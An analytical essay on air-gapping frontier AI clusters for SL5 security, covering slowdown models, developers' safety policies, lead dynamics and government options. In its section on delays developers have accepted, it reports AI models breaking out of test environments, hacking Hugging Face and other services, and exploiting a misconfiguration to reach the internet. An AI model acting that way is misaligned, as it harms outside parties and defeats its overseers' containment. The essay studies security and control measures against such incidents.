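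A developer that serves one model and protects another also has to consider how closely the two are related. If the internal model is the public one with a few more months of reinforcement learning, a thief who has stolen the public weights needs only the differences. If these compress to a tenth of the full size, or 200 gigabytes, they would cross a 250-kilobit-per-second link in 74 days instead of two years. The developer would have to lower the bandwidth limit, or pretrain the internal model separately so that the public weights are of little use in reconstructing it.

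## How much isolation slows the work

On an isolated network, researchers wait for signatures and can't use another site's machines, and technicians wait for parts to be inspected. To work out how much these constraints slow a whole research programme, a developer has to know how much of the programme each one affects.

### A simple model

Suppose a connected developer needs one unit of time for a programme. On an isolated network, a share p of the work takes k times as long and the rest takes as long as before. The isolated programme then takes

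T = 1 − p + pk

With p = 0.3 and k = 2, T is 1.3, so a 12-month programme takes 15.6 months. The table gives the length of the same programme for other values.

| Share of the work affected | 1.5 times as long | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6 months | 13.2 months | 16.8 months | 22.8 months |
| 30% | 13.8 months | 15.6 months | 26.4 months | 44.4 months |
| 50% | 15 months | 18 months | 36 months | 66 months |

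Slowing a tenth of the work tenfold adds more time than slowing half of it twofold. A developer could therefore survey most of its staff, hear few complaints, and still be delayed a year by a problem that affects one small team.

The share p refers to calendar time, not working hours, so a delay matters only when other work has to wait for it. If staff screen next month's data while the current run is training, for example, the screening can take twice as long without delaying other work.

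A real programme contains many kinds of work, each with its own k. The extra time is the sum of p(k − 1) over all of them. The figures below are assumptions rather than measurements.

| Work | Share of a 12-month programme | Times as long | Months added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 30% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Experiments on small models | 30% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Preparing data and software | 15% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
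| Trying new code on the frontier model | 10% | 4 | 3.6 |
| Planning, writing and discussion | 15% | 1 | 0 |

This programme takes about 17.6 months, and nearly two-thirds of the delay comes from a tenth of the work. If the developer lets the researchers doing that work run unsigned code on the weights in a small disconnected room, and their k falls from 4 to 1.5, the programme takes 14.6 months. Eliminating all the other delays in the table instead would shorten it only to 15.6 months.

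Isolation could slow research by a larger percentage as AI automates more of the work, unless the developer also automates most of the checking. If human review adds 1.2 months to a 12-month programme, the slowdown is 10 per cent. If AI then halves the time everything else takes but people review no faster, the same 1.2 months is a 20 per cent slowdown on a six-month programme.

### Building, idle accelerators and slower research

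The model covers only the period after the move, not the time the developer needs to build the site beforehand. The SL5 Task Force's target of switching to SL5 within six months assumes that a developer has already made the preparations that take years. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an earlier description of the project from the Institute for Security and Technology, gave a range of three to six months for the switch.

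Starting without preparation would probably take longer. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, reports a poll of 27 people at an AI security workshop in November 2024. Only six agreed that bringing a whole frontier AI effort to SL5 would take less than six months if the American government made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget of more than $100 billion, while 15 disagreed.

In a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean forecasts that a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to raise protection of the weights from SL3 to SL5. The basis for this figure is thin. In a second poll, ten participants gave a 33 per cent chance that the government would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months of learning that China had stolen a highly capable model, and Dean doubled the six months. He also assumes that AI is already helping with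 much of the work.

Staff can keep using the old cluster while the new one is built, so construction need not slow research, but the move does. Suppose a team loses two months to the move and then works on programmes that take 1.3 times as long. A year after the move begins, the team has done work that would have taken 7.7 months on a connected cluster, so it is 4.3 months behind. After two years it is 7.1 months behind. The two months are lost only once, but the lag from slower work grows for as long as the isolation lasts. A developer could limit the lag by preparing early and isolating only when a model becomes dangerous enough to need it.

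Idle accelerator time is the easiest loss to make up. If waiting for signed code takes up 8 per cent of a run, about 9 per cent more accelerators would restore the lost output, provided the developer can buy and power them. Security features may also slow the accelerators while they are working. For example, the draft SL5 Standard requires encryption of data travelling between accelerators, and large training runs move a lot of this data. A developer can measure the effect in an afternoon by running the same job with encryption on and off.

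Slower research is harder to make up for. A researcher who gets four results a day instead of 24 can't use extra machines to recover the other 20, because each experiment depends on what the last one showed. Testing several guesses at once helps a little, and AI agents can make many more guesses than people can. But the developer then uses computing power on experiments that a researcher with quick results would have skipped.

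### Anthropic's mock secure research environment

Anthropic has tried to measure how much isolation slows its work. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) lists dated goals and reports whether the company has met them. A goal from 19 February 2026 was to begin one to three "moonshot" security projects by 1 April. The first candidate was a working "mock secure research environment", a very small simulation of the company's main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security. It would include isolated networks, "green lines" for limited remote connections, and matching physical security. One purpose was to measure the effect of these restrictions on productivity.

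The original goal appears in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has completed or changed. Each project was supposed to give a working answer to its main open questions within six months. Another candidate was a pilot in which staff would do all their work, including research and training, through programming interfaces and never access the raw weights. Anthropic didn't choose this pilot, which would have tested something close to the query interface of a weight enclave.

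On 2 April, Anthropic announced that it had chosen the mock environment and a method for proving which set of weights produced a given output. The first phase of the mock environment was mostly paperwork. By 15 May, the team would list the components it needed and do a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. It would decide what to do next within two weeks of finishing. Anthropic warned that it might give the project a lower priority after that.

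On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September and shifted resources to a broad programme of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety in the near term. It also said that after initial discussions it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It still planned to finish the first phase, hoping to reach a more confident view.

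This scepticism deserves some weight, because Anthropic knows its own workflows and had already had outbound limits in place for a year. But it came from discussions, before the company had built anything or completed the cost analysis. Anthropic also didn't say which problem seemed hardest. It might have doubted that it could build the facilities in time, or that researchers could work in them, and these problems need different solutions.

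Anthropic reported on the project again on 19 October and said it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of the goal. It had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security, listed the controls it would need, and studied the systems that would take longest to adapt to isolation. Most of the effort went into prototype environments where staff ran workloads to test how much productivity they lost. This went further than the inventory and analysis planned in April.

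The team gave other work priority over matching physical security. But many of the delays for people come from the physical rules. A researcher can use an isolated test network from an ordinary desk, without the secure rooms, escorts and two-person rule of the SL5 draft. Unless Anthropic adds an estimate for these rules, its measurements will probably understate how much isolation slows human researchers. The measurements could be much more accurate for AI agents, which don't use the rooms.

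Neither the roadmap nor the archive gives a figure for how much isolation reduces productivity. The October update mentions the inventory but not the results of the cost analysis. Anthropic may have unreleased figures, since it redacts the public roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the complete version.

The update doesn't revisit the scepticism expressed in May either, but Anthropic's plans suggest that it found at least part of the approach workable. It has begun putting the controls from its inventory into production and intends to run inference systems in isolated environments soon. Inference is the easier case, so a successful isolated inference system would provide little evidence about the tenth of the work in the table above that accounts for most of the delay.

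Anthropic thinks its systems might automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The roadmap lists the mock environment among the projects Anthropic expects to finish by then, but its current list of goals has no new target for isolated training. Physical security for data centres is now part of the broad programme of improvements, which has a target date of 1 July 2027.

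### The SL5 Task Force's prototype

The SL5 Task Force plans to cover the physical side that Anthropic left out. Its project page at MATS says that the task force will build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier developers this year, and that the world will need the technology within one to two years. Recruits would test the site's physical security in person and work on designs that keep costs down. The page lists measuring researchers' productivity behind an air gap as work still to be done, and gives no results.

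According to Simplify's *Security Level 5*, a profile on a jobs website, the task force's Project MoAT is building a mock data centre of 1 to 2 megawatts to test security controls before developers adopt them. If all of that power went to accelerators, at 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling and servers, the site could hold roughly 700 to 1,300. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need 150 megawatts.

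A site of this size would be large enough for useful tests of daily work. Researchers could import packages, train small models, send code for signing and request results through a capped link, and each would take about as long as at a full-size site. The prototype might also reveal some problems of scale. A storage problem that appeared with 60 machines, or about 480 accelerators, kept a training program on Lablup's cluster from starting for eight hours. The prototype would reveal much less about repairs in a cluster where hundreds of machines fail every week.

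The task force exists to give developers the option of SL5, so it has an incentive to show that SL5 is workable. Measurements made jointly with a developer's own engineers would be more convincing, because those engineers would have to work under SL5.

### Experience from classified computing

Government laboratories have run supercomputers on isolated networks for decades, and these machines resemble training clusters. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (draft, July 2026) notes that supercomputer architecture has strongly influenced AI data centres, and draws on supercomputing to analyse threats to these centres and gaps in their security. At the NIST workshop that month, Lowell Wofford of Amazon Web Services compared security patterns in the two fields in a talk titled "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?"

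Some delays in classified computing should be similar in isolated AI training. Replacing a failed part, bringing in an uncleared technician or carrying a disc across a boundary involves much the same steps whether the machine simulates explosions or trains a language model. A laboratory with good maintenance records could get a realistic k for this kind of work by comparing the time from failure to repair on its open and classified machines.

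The laboratories' experience is a less useful guide to research speed. A simulation program may stay in use for many years, so a week spent checking a change to it is a relatively short delay. Frontier AI researchers change their code daily and often discard it after one experiment. The laboratories also hire people who expect to need a clearance, whereas an AI developer would impose vetting on staff who didn't expect it when they joined. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that American clearance processes were too slow for the AI industry and that frontier engineers wouldn't agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

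At Los Alamos, about three months passed between the delivery of OpenAI's o3 for the Venado supercomputer and the model's use on the classified network. Venado spent part of that time on open science, so the interval doesn't show how much isolation slowed the work. A better measure would compare how long the same jobs took, from first request to usable result, before and after Venado moved to the classified network.

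Another measure, suggested by isolated government clouds, is the time between a new software version's public release and its arrival inside the cloud. A lag of several months would hardly matter to an agency that uses a stable service, so its k could be near 1. The same lag could give a very large k for a team with new accelerators, because the team may need a library that is only days old.

### Published estimates of the slowdown

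Estimates of how much high security slows AI research range from almost nothing to a complete halt, mostly because they refer to different security measures. In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional American developer closes many of the high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres after China steals a model. The scenario describes this as a quick fix that slows progress fairly little. That is plausible for a training cluster, but it isn't based on any measurement.

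Dean's forecast focuses more on when each level of security might arrive than on how much it would slow the work. Its table of slowdowns covers the effects of sabotage between the United States and China. In this forecast, American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by 40 per cent by December 2027, even though that project has moved its staff and data centre into an isolated zone. Chinese attacks slow the American project by 5 per cent.

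These figures suggest that isolation could save time by preventing sabotage, which the simple model leaves out. A developer whose programmes take 1.3 times as long works at 77 per cent of its former pace, so isolation would make up for the lost time only if it prevented sabotage that would have slowed work by at least 23 per cent. Dean's forecast for the American side is well below this, and a developer in that position would need to justify isolation mainly by what it protects.

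The forecast also pairs isolation with automated research. Between December 2026 and December 2027, the number of American employees with access to important recent research falls from 2,000 to 100, while the factor by which AI speeds up research rises from 2 to 1,000. If AI did almost all the research, slower work by people would hardly affect the overall pace. Without that much automation, cutting off 95 per cent of a research staff from the latest ideas would be a severe loss.

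Thiergart told her audience that that kind of compartmentalisation, the extreme separation of information typical of American insider-threat programmes, would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for the AI industry. She didn't quantify the loss, but the reasoning is clear enough. When researchers can't see each other's results, they repeat failed experiments and miss ideas that combine two teams' work. An isolated network doesn't require this separation, because colleagues can still talk freely inside it. A developer that adopts both measures should estimate separately how much each one slows the work.

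Engineers who have debated isolation online disagree about how disruptive it would be. One wrote software on an isolated military network for about six years and calls the work annoying but doable. This engineer thinks a well-funded developer could build something more comfortable than existing government systems. Another, with experience in formal security work, expects the protection needed against a top-priority state operation to more or less shut a company down.

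The first view is based on direct experience, but with software that may have changed much more slowly than a frontier training program. The second depends on the level of protection it assumes, a defence that holds for two years against one of the strongest attackers in the world. That may require more than the isolated network in the SL5 draft. Both views could be right if isolation itself is tolerable but full protection against a determined state is not.

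Another argument in the debate is that isolation slows work more as programmers come to depend on AI tools. A team that uses ten outside products would need ten agreements to install them on its isolated network, and servers to run them. Frontier developers would have less trouble than most companies because they can run their own models inside the network. They would still lose products that depend on a supplier's online service, and their engineers would have to rebuild or replace the ones they missed.

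Some slowdown may also be temporary, because researchers adapt their methods to the limits they work under. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* discusses bandwidth limits and memory wipes as ways to check that developers keep to an agreement. According to the paper, such measures would probably slow training with current algorithms, but there is no fundamental reason they would have to slow research if developers had powerful AI that could quickly invent new algorithms. An outbound limit should be easier to adapt to than memory wipes, because it doesn't disturb the training computation itself. Google's DiLoCo work has already shown that training across several sites can need much less bandwidth than researchers once assumed.

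None of these estimates gives a value of k for a defined piece of work, but they do suggest where the disagreement lies. Closing fast connections out of a training cluster probably slows the work only a little, while hiding research from most of the research staff probably slows it a great deal. The slowdown from a complete isolated network is somewhere between the two and depends heavily on how well the developer designs the network.

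### What a good measurement would compare

The best test of how much isolation slows the work would randomly assign similar researchers to a connected or an isolated network and give both groups the same kinds of task. If researchers chose for themselves, those who picked the isolated network might be unusually patient or have projects that suit it. Both groups would also need the same models and computing power, because otherwise a shortage of accelerators could look like an effect of isolation.

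The tasks should include debugging a training run, adding a new package, comparing two small models, and trying an unfamiliar interpretability method on a large one. The developer needs a separate k for each task and a record of how much of its normal programme that task represents. It should measure the time to a result that colleagues accept, because a team under pressure could keep to its schedule by running fewer experiments or checking them less carefully.

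A large slowdown is much easier to detect than a small one. Suppose the time for similar tasks typically varies by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, then requires about 21 tasks on each network. Detecting a 20 per cent increase with the same reliability requires about 300 on each. A prototype with a handful of users could therefore reveal the worst bottlenecks, but it couldn't show that the overall slowdown was small.

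AI agents make larger tests practical. A person who has solved a problem can't attempt it afresh, but a developer can reset an agent and give it the identical task on the other network. Hundreds of repetitions would give a precise k for importing packages, sending code through the boundary and running confined experiments. The developer would still need people to test the rooms, escorts and duty rotas, with the full physical rules in force.

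The test should also last for several months. In the first weeks, staff lose time to missing packages and unfamiliar procedures while the security team fixes the worst faults. Later results would give a better estimate of the permanent slowdown, though the early ones would show what a sudden emergency move would be like. A developer could publish both sets as ratios, since learning that one kind of work took 1.4 times as long in isolation wouldn't help a competitor train a model.

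## Whether developers will adopt isolation

Even if a developer knew exactly how much isolation would slow its work, it would still have to decide whether it could tolerate the delay. That depends largely on what its competitors do, as the leading companies acknowledge in their published safety policies. Their conduct during a series of incidents in 2026 is better evidence than those policies of how much delay they will accept.

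### What the policies promise

No leading developer appears to have promised to train its models on an isolated network. METR's 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists weight security as an element of 11 policies, but a policy can include it without specifying a level of protection.

Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in February. The previous version required Anthropic to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

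Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its plans for itself differ most for AI that can automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic recommends that every developer at that stage make a strong argument that stolen weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if the thief has a leading state's support. It expects this to require roughly SL4. For itself, it promises only to monitor its internal AI development closely and to pursue ambitious security research, including the mock secure environment. SL4 includes a hardware limit on outbound data but not an isolated network, so every developer could follow Anthropic's recommendation without isolating its network at the stage for which the SL5 Task Force wrote its draft.

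Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on competitors. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
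| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors at or near this stage have contained catastrophic risk | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

If a competitor ran an isolated training cluster at moderate cost, Anthropic would have to try to match it. But developers keep most of their security arrangements secret, so Anthropic might never get strong enough evidence that one had done this. Anthropic can also act without any of these triggers, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks it should.

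OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, which is easy to do if that developer has very weak ones.

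The framework requires extra security during development for models with "Critical" capabilities. OpenAI first used this rating on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* gave it to Astra for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause on competitors may change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists encryption, approval by several people and sandboxes with restricted outbound traffic among the company's controls. Its security section mentions neither a RAND level nor an isolated network.

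Google DeepMind did refer to RAND's security levels in its 2025 policy. According to Nevo, it planned to raise security to SL2, which isn't designed to stop crime syndicates or insiders, for models that substantially help someone cause mass casualties. In the February 2025 version, which Nevo cites, the company recommended higher levels for models that speed up or automate AI research. It also warned that whether it adopted the policy's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

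Developers can revise these policies at any time. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic decided that the security standard didn't have to cover sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

### How much delay developers have accepted

OpenAI accepted its largest known delays after its own models had escaped. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several other services. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement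 learning run was still on hold when OpenAI described these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI introduced stronger sandboxes for code that models write, more barriers between risky work and the internet, and automated monitoring of models that use tools. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model runs it covered. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they have to pause the activity. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total.

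Another escape followed in September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story from October, reports that an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October after barring internet access for frontier training.

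OpenAI lost at most about six weeks of this work to the two pauses combined, not counting the longer delay to its largest run. Losing six weeks in a year is equivalent to every task taking 1.13 times as long, which is less than the factor of 1.3 in the earlier example of an isolated research programme. OpenAI could also end each pause once it had fixed particular faults, whereas an isolated network would slow work for as long as it was in use.

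Barring models from the internet is also a smaller change than isolating a cluster, because the developer can keep the connections its staff use. Outside experts who called for stricter measures after the July incident were mostly concerned with testing, which is much easier to isolate than training. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reported their view that evaluations of the most capable hacking models might need a completely air-gapped environment.

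Anthropic has behaved similarly. It suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after its models misbehaved on real websites. In May, when it had no such incident to respond to, it gave broad security improvements priority over its isolation project. Both companies have accepted weeks of disruption to contain models that had already caused trouble, but neither has announced a lasting slowdown to prevent theft.

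### How long a lead would last

Developers' leads over their competitors are short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared the best publicly available closed models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. From benchmark scores, he estimated that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed models, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

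Let L be a developer's lead in months, and suppose that work takes k times as long under isolation. The developer then makes 1/k months of progress each month. A follower that keeps up the developer's former pace will catch up after t months:

t = L / (1 − 1/k)

| Lead | k = 1.1 | k = 1.3 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11 months | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 3 months | 33 months | 13 months | 9 months | 6 months |
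| 6 months | 66 months | 26 months | 18 months | 12 months |

If the developer has a three-month lead and k is 1.3, the follower catches up after 13 months. If the developer also loses two months moving to the isolated network, the follower catches up about six months after the move begins. The lead would last longer if the follower depended on imitating the developer's models, because slowing the developer would then slow the follower too.

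Leads among the top companies can disappear within days. On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, five points above the previous record, which OpenAI held. At the recent trend of about 14 points a year, five points is roughly four months of progress. By 17 November, Epoch AI had reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Release dates exaggerate these swings because both companies have unreleased models, but neither could count on a lead long enough to stay ahead through even a modest slowdown.

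The competitors most likely to overtake an isolated developer are probably not the ones most likely to steal from it. Isolation would slow Anthropic relative to OpenAI, for example, while mainly protecting its weights from foreign states. For a company that cares only about its lead, isolation is usually a bad choice. With a k of 1.3, the company loses 2.8 months of progress a year. Suppose a theft would wipe out a three-month lead and isolation would certainly prevent it. Isolation would then protect the company's lead on average only if the chance of a theft in a given year were above 92 per cent. If the company could reduce k to 1.05, that threshold would fall to 19 per cent.

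This calculation leaves out the harm thieves might do to others with the model. This gap is central to Nevo's case for government involvement, because companies bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems. For instance, if a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a war, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. A company also puts itself at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security and its competitors don't.

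### The case for having SL5 ready

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of isolation ready by 2028 or 2029, but isn't asking them to accept the slowdown today. Its best argument is that some preparations can't be hurried. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a developer can't influence a chip's design once the chip has been designed, and work on secure buildings and staff vetting also has to start early. Even a company that doubts it will ever isolate its cluster has reason to prepare, because it might change its mind when the stakes are higher and there is no time left to build.

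But the schedule may already be too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the current path, automated AI research, the draft's main use case, will arrive before SL5. Anthropic thinks it could reach a similar point as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the option is due.

Thiergart agrees with the critics that government-style compartments and relocation would burden AI companies too much. In her 2025 talk, she concluded that the industry should adapt government methods where it can and otherwise invent new ones. The secure city offices in the SL5 draft are one such adaptation, since they let researchers stay where they live.

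Her argument for going ahead anyway is mainly about sabotage. Once AI does much of the research, progress may accelerate so quickly that a developer set back by days, weeks or months never catches up. Rivals who are nearly level then have a strong incentive to sabotage each other, even if neither needs to steal anything. This is a good reason to protect a cluster, but it also makes the slowdown from isolation more dangerous. If losing a few weeks could be decisive, a developer can't comfortably give up 2.8 months a year for security. The argument therefore favours isolation only if it delays the developer less than the sabotage it prevents would. Letting AI agents do most of the work inside the isolated network could shorten the delay, because they don't need escorts or secure rooms.

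### Government-owned facilities

Nevo's solution is for the American government to build and own the secure facilities. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would begin with the small inference pilots, and full-scale data centres would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Public-private partnerships would operate them, as they do the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo also wants the government to help chipmakers use its anti-tamper technology, and to have the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly practice attacks on important AI systems.

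This plan would address several problems that a company can't solve alone. The government has counterintelligence services and can change the law to allow stricter vetting, as it has for nuclear plants. If it pays for the buildings, no developer has to spend money on them that its competitors can spend on accelerators. The pilots could also be used in an emergency to hold models that developers discover to be dangerous only after training them.

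The main weakness of a government-owned site is how long it would take to build. A feasibility study, a pilot and a full-scale site could take most of a decade if done one after another, so the government would have to overlap them. Public ownership also wouldn't make research behind an air gap any faster, and a company might hesitate to bring its most valuable work into a building that the government controls. Nevo responds to worries about the slowdown much as the task force does, arguing that creating the option doesn't by itself slow anyone and that the government can decide later whether to require its use.

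### Hardening connected systems

There is also a strong case for improving the security of connected systems. Ordinary hardening, such as closing unused connections, fixing flaws and restricting access, helps against the far more common attacks that RAND places below SL5. It also protects models that serve the public, which a developer can't isolate. Anthropic bases its broad improvement programme on the view that security depends on the weakest link, and therefore on getting many small things right.

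AI is also making hardening cheaper. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. In November, it announced a security sprint in which researchers from the start-up Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. Most of this work would still be useful if the developer later isolated its cluster, because an intruder inside an isolated network exploits the same kinds of flaw.

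OpenAI's experience also shows how hard it is to close every gap. In August, it said it had designed its new controls so that compromising a single workload or service wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. Within weeks, a misconfiguration gave a model limited internet access. OpenAI was still moving work to the new controls in August, so they may not have covered the affected system. But in October, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, and an attacker with a thousand specialists would presumably find more.

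Hardening should probably come before isolation where both need the same security engineers, as they did at Anthropic in May. The two compete much less for the people who design buildings or buy chips, so a developer could have its security engineers harden the connected network while others begin the slow preparations for an isolated one.

### Isolating part of the work

A developer could start by isolating inference, as Anthropic plans to do. The first site could use current accelerators in part of an existing building, so the developer wouldn't have to wait for new construction or chips. The developer would learn how to import software, vet staff and handle failures while the model stayed the same.

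Isolating inference first protects a model only after training. Suppose a developer trains a model on a connected cluster for three months and then uses it on an isolated network for nine months. An attacker already in the training cluster has three months to copy the model, and sending out a terabyte at 10 megabits per second takes only about nine days. The developer also has to delete the weights and every checkpoint from the connected cluster after the move. Isolating inference first still stops later thefts, and it is useful practice for isolating training.

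Developers could instead isolate only their most capable models, as the SL5 draft allows. If 30 per cent of a programme's work needs these models and takes twice as long in isolation, the whole programme takes 1.3 times as long. If AI assistance raises that share to 60 per cent, the programme takes 1.6 times as long. Isolating only these models therefore saves less time as researchers use them for more of their work.

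The developer also chooses which models to cover, and a company under commercial pressure can set the threshold just above its current best model. An outside body could set the threshold instead. Covering fewer models reduces the number of accelerators and secure rooms a developer needs. The accelerators still need the same security features, though, so a small enclave that fully met the draft would have to wait as long for those features as a large one.

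### Building now and isolating later

Preparing a site costs much less than working in isolation. At the $30,000 per accelerator assumed earlier, 100,000 accelerators cost $3 billion. If secure construction and chip features added 5 per cent, the developer would pay $150 million once. The cluster provides about $1.75 billion of computing time a year, and a slowdown from isolation by a factor of 1.3 could waste $400 million of that. A developer that expected to need isolation for even six months might reasonably pay for the preparation.

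Deciding when to switch to an isolated cluster is harder. If switching takes six months, the developer has to begin six months before it has a model that would be dangerous if stolen. If it starts later, an intruder could copy the weights before the switch is complete, and isolating the original afterwards wouldn't undo the theft. The developer therefore needs an early warning and the willingness to act on it, when its competitors may be moving faster than ever.

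At the time of Anthropic's August risk report, METR thought the company's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. If Anthropic had treated this possible warning as its signal to switch to a finished SL5 site, it could have completed the switch by about February 2027. On the task force's schedule, the site won't exist until 2028 or 2029.

In the meantime, developers could isolate what they can with current equipment. A hardware cap on outbound traffic needs no new accelerators, and a developer could disconnect an existing cluster from outside networks after bringing in the software and staff. Current accelerators would still rely on the servers around them for some of their protection, and the building might leak radio signals. These measures would therefore fall short of SL5, but they would remove the easiest way to take a full copy of the weights.

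Anthropic may have an opportunity to build for isolation from the start. In October it added goals for data centre physical security and platform security, because it is building more of its own data centres and running more machines without a cloud provider's software. It can still change the plans for these sites cheaply, since secure rooms, interlocking doors and space for shielded racks cost much less to include in a new building than to add to one full of working accelerators.

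### What could change the incentives

A known theft of frontier weights would probably change developers' minds faster than arguments would. OpenAI introduced its new controls after the press reported an incident that affected other companies. But a thief has good reason to keep quiet, and the developer may never find out. Even if it does, isolation will protect only its later models. A theft from a competitor could warn a developer without the loss of its own weights, but only if the competitor disclosed it.

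Governments could also reward developers for isolating their clusters. Thiergart suggests linking cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to a developer's security level. The exemptions would probably be worth more. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators that draws 150 megawatts uses about 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year, so a discount of $20 per megawatt-hour saves $26 million. If an exemption let the same cluster open three months earlier, the developer would gain computing time worth about $440 million. The head start would also matter competitively, since leads between developers last weeks.

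A legal requirement would remove much of the disadvantage against domestic competitors if it made every American frontier developer isolate models above the same threshold. American developers could still lose ground to foreign ones. At a k of 1.3, a three-month lead over the best Chinese open-weight model would last 13 months if the Chinese developer kept up its pace without American help. A mandate would therefore be easier to defend if it came with funding and a tested design that kept k low. An international agreement could also help by reducing the security each developer needs, since under Anthropic's policy, competitors bound by a credible safety regime don't count as threats to each other's weights.

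The White House has begun with voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. The commitments do not require isolation, and nobody could build an SL5 site by those dates.

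The auditors could matter more than the deadlines, because they may see security arrangements that companies hide from each other. Suppose an auditor confirmed that one developer trained behind a strict outbound cap with few drawbacks. That evidence would trigger Anthropic's commitment to match a competitor's better safeguard. OpenAI could lower a safeguard only after confirming that a competitor's protection was weaker. An auditor could provide either kind of evidence without publishing details that would help an attacker.

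Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed going much further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called for legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture".

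The proposed wait is about as long as the delay that a well-designed isolated network might cause. If a new generation of models normally takes 12 months, the wait would extend this to at most 14 or 15 months, because other research could continue during it. The isolated programme in the earlier example took 14.6 months when researchers could run unsigned code on the weights in a small disconnected room. The head of a leading developer has therefore publicly supported a delay of this size, provided competitors have to accept it too.

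A wait of 60 to 90 days would be too short for a developer's first move to SL5 if the move took the full six months, even with a finished site. It would be long enough to install a new model in an enclave that was already running, test the signed tools and train staff before the model began helping with research. But if the law required only the wait, each developer could decide whether to isolate the model afterwards, and a developer that isolated its model would still work more slowly than competitors that didn't. The law would have to require isolation as well to remove that disadvantage.
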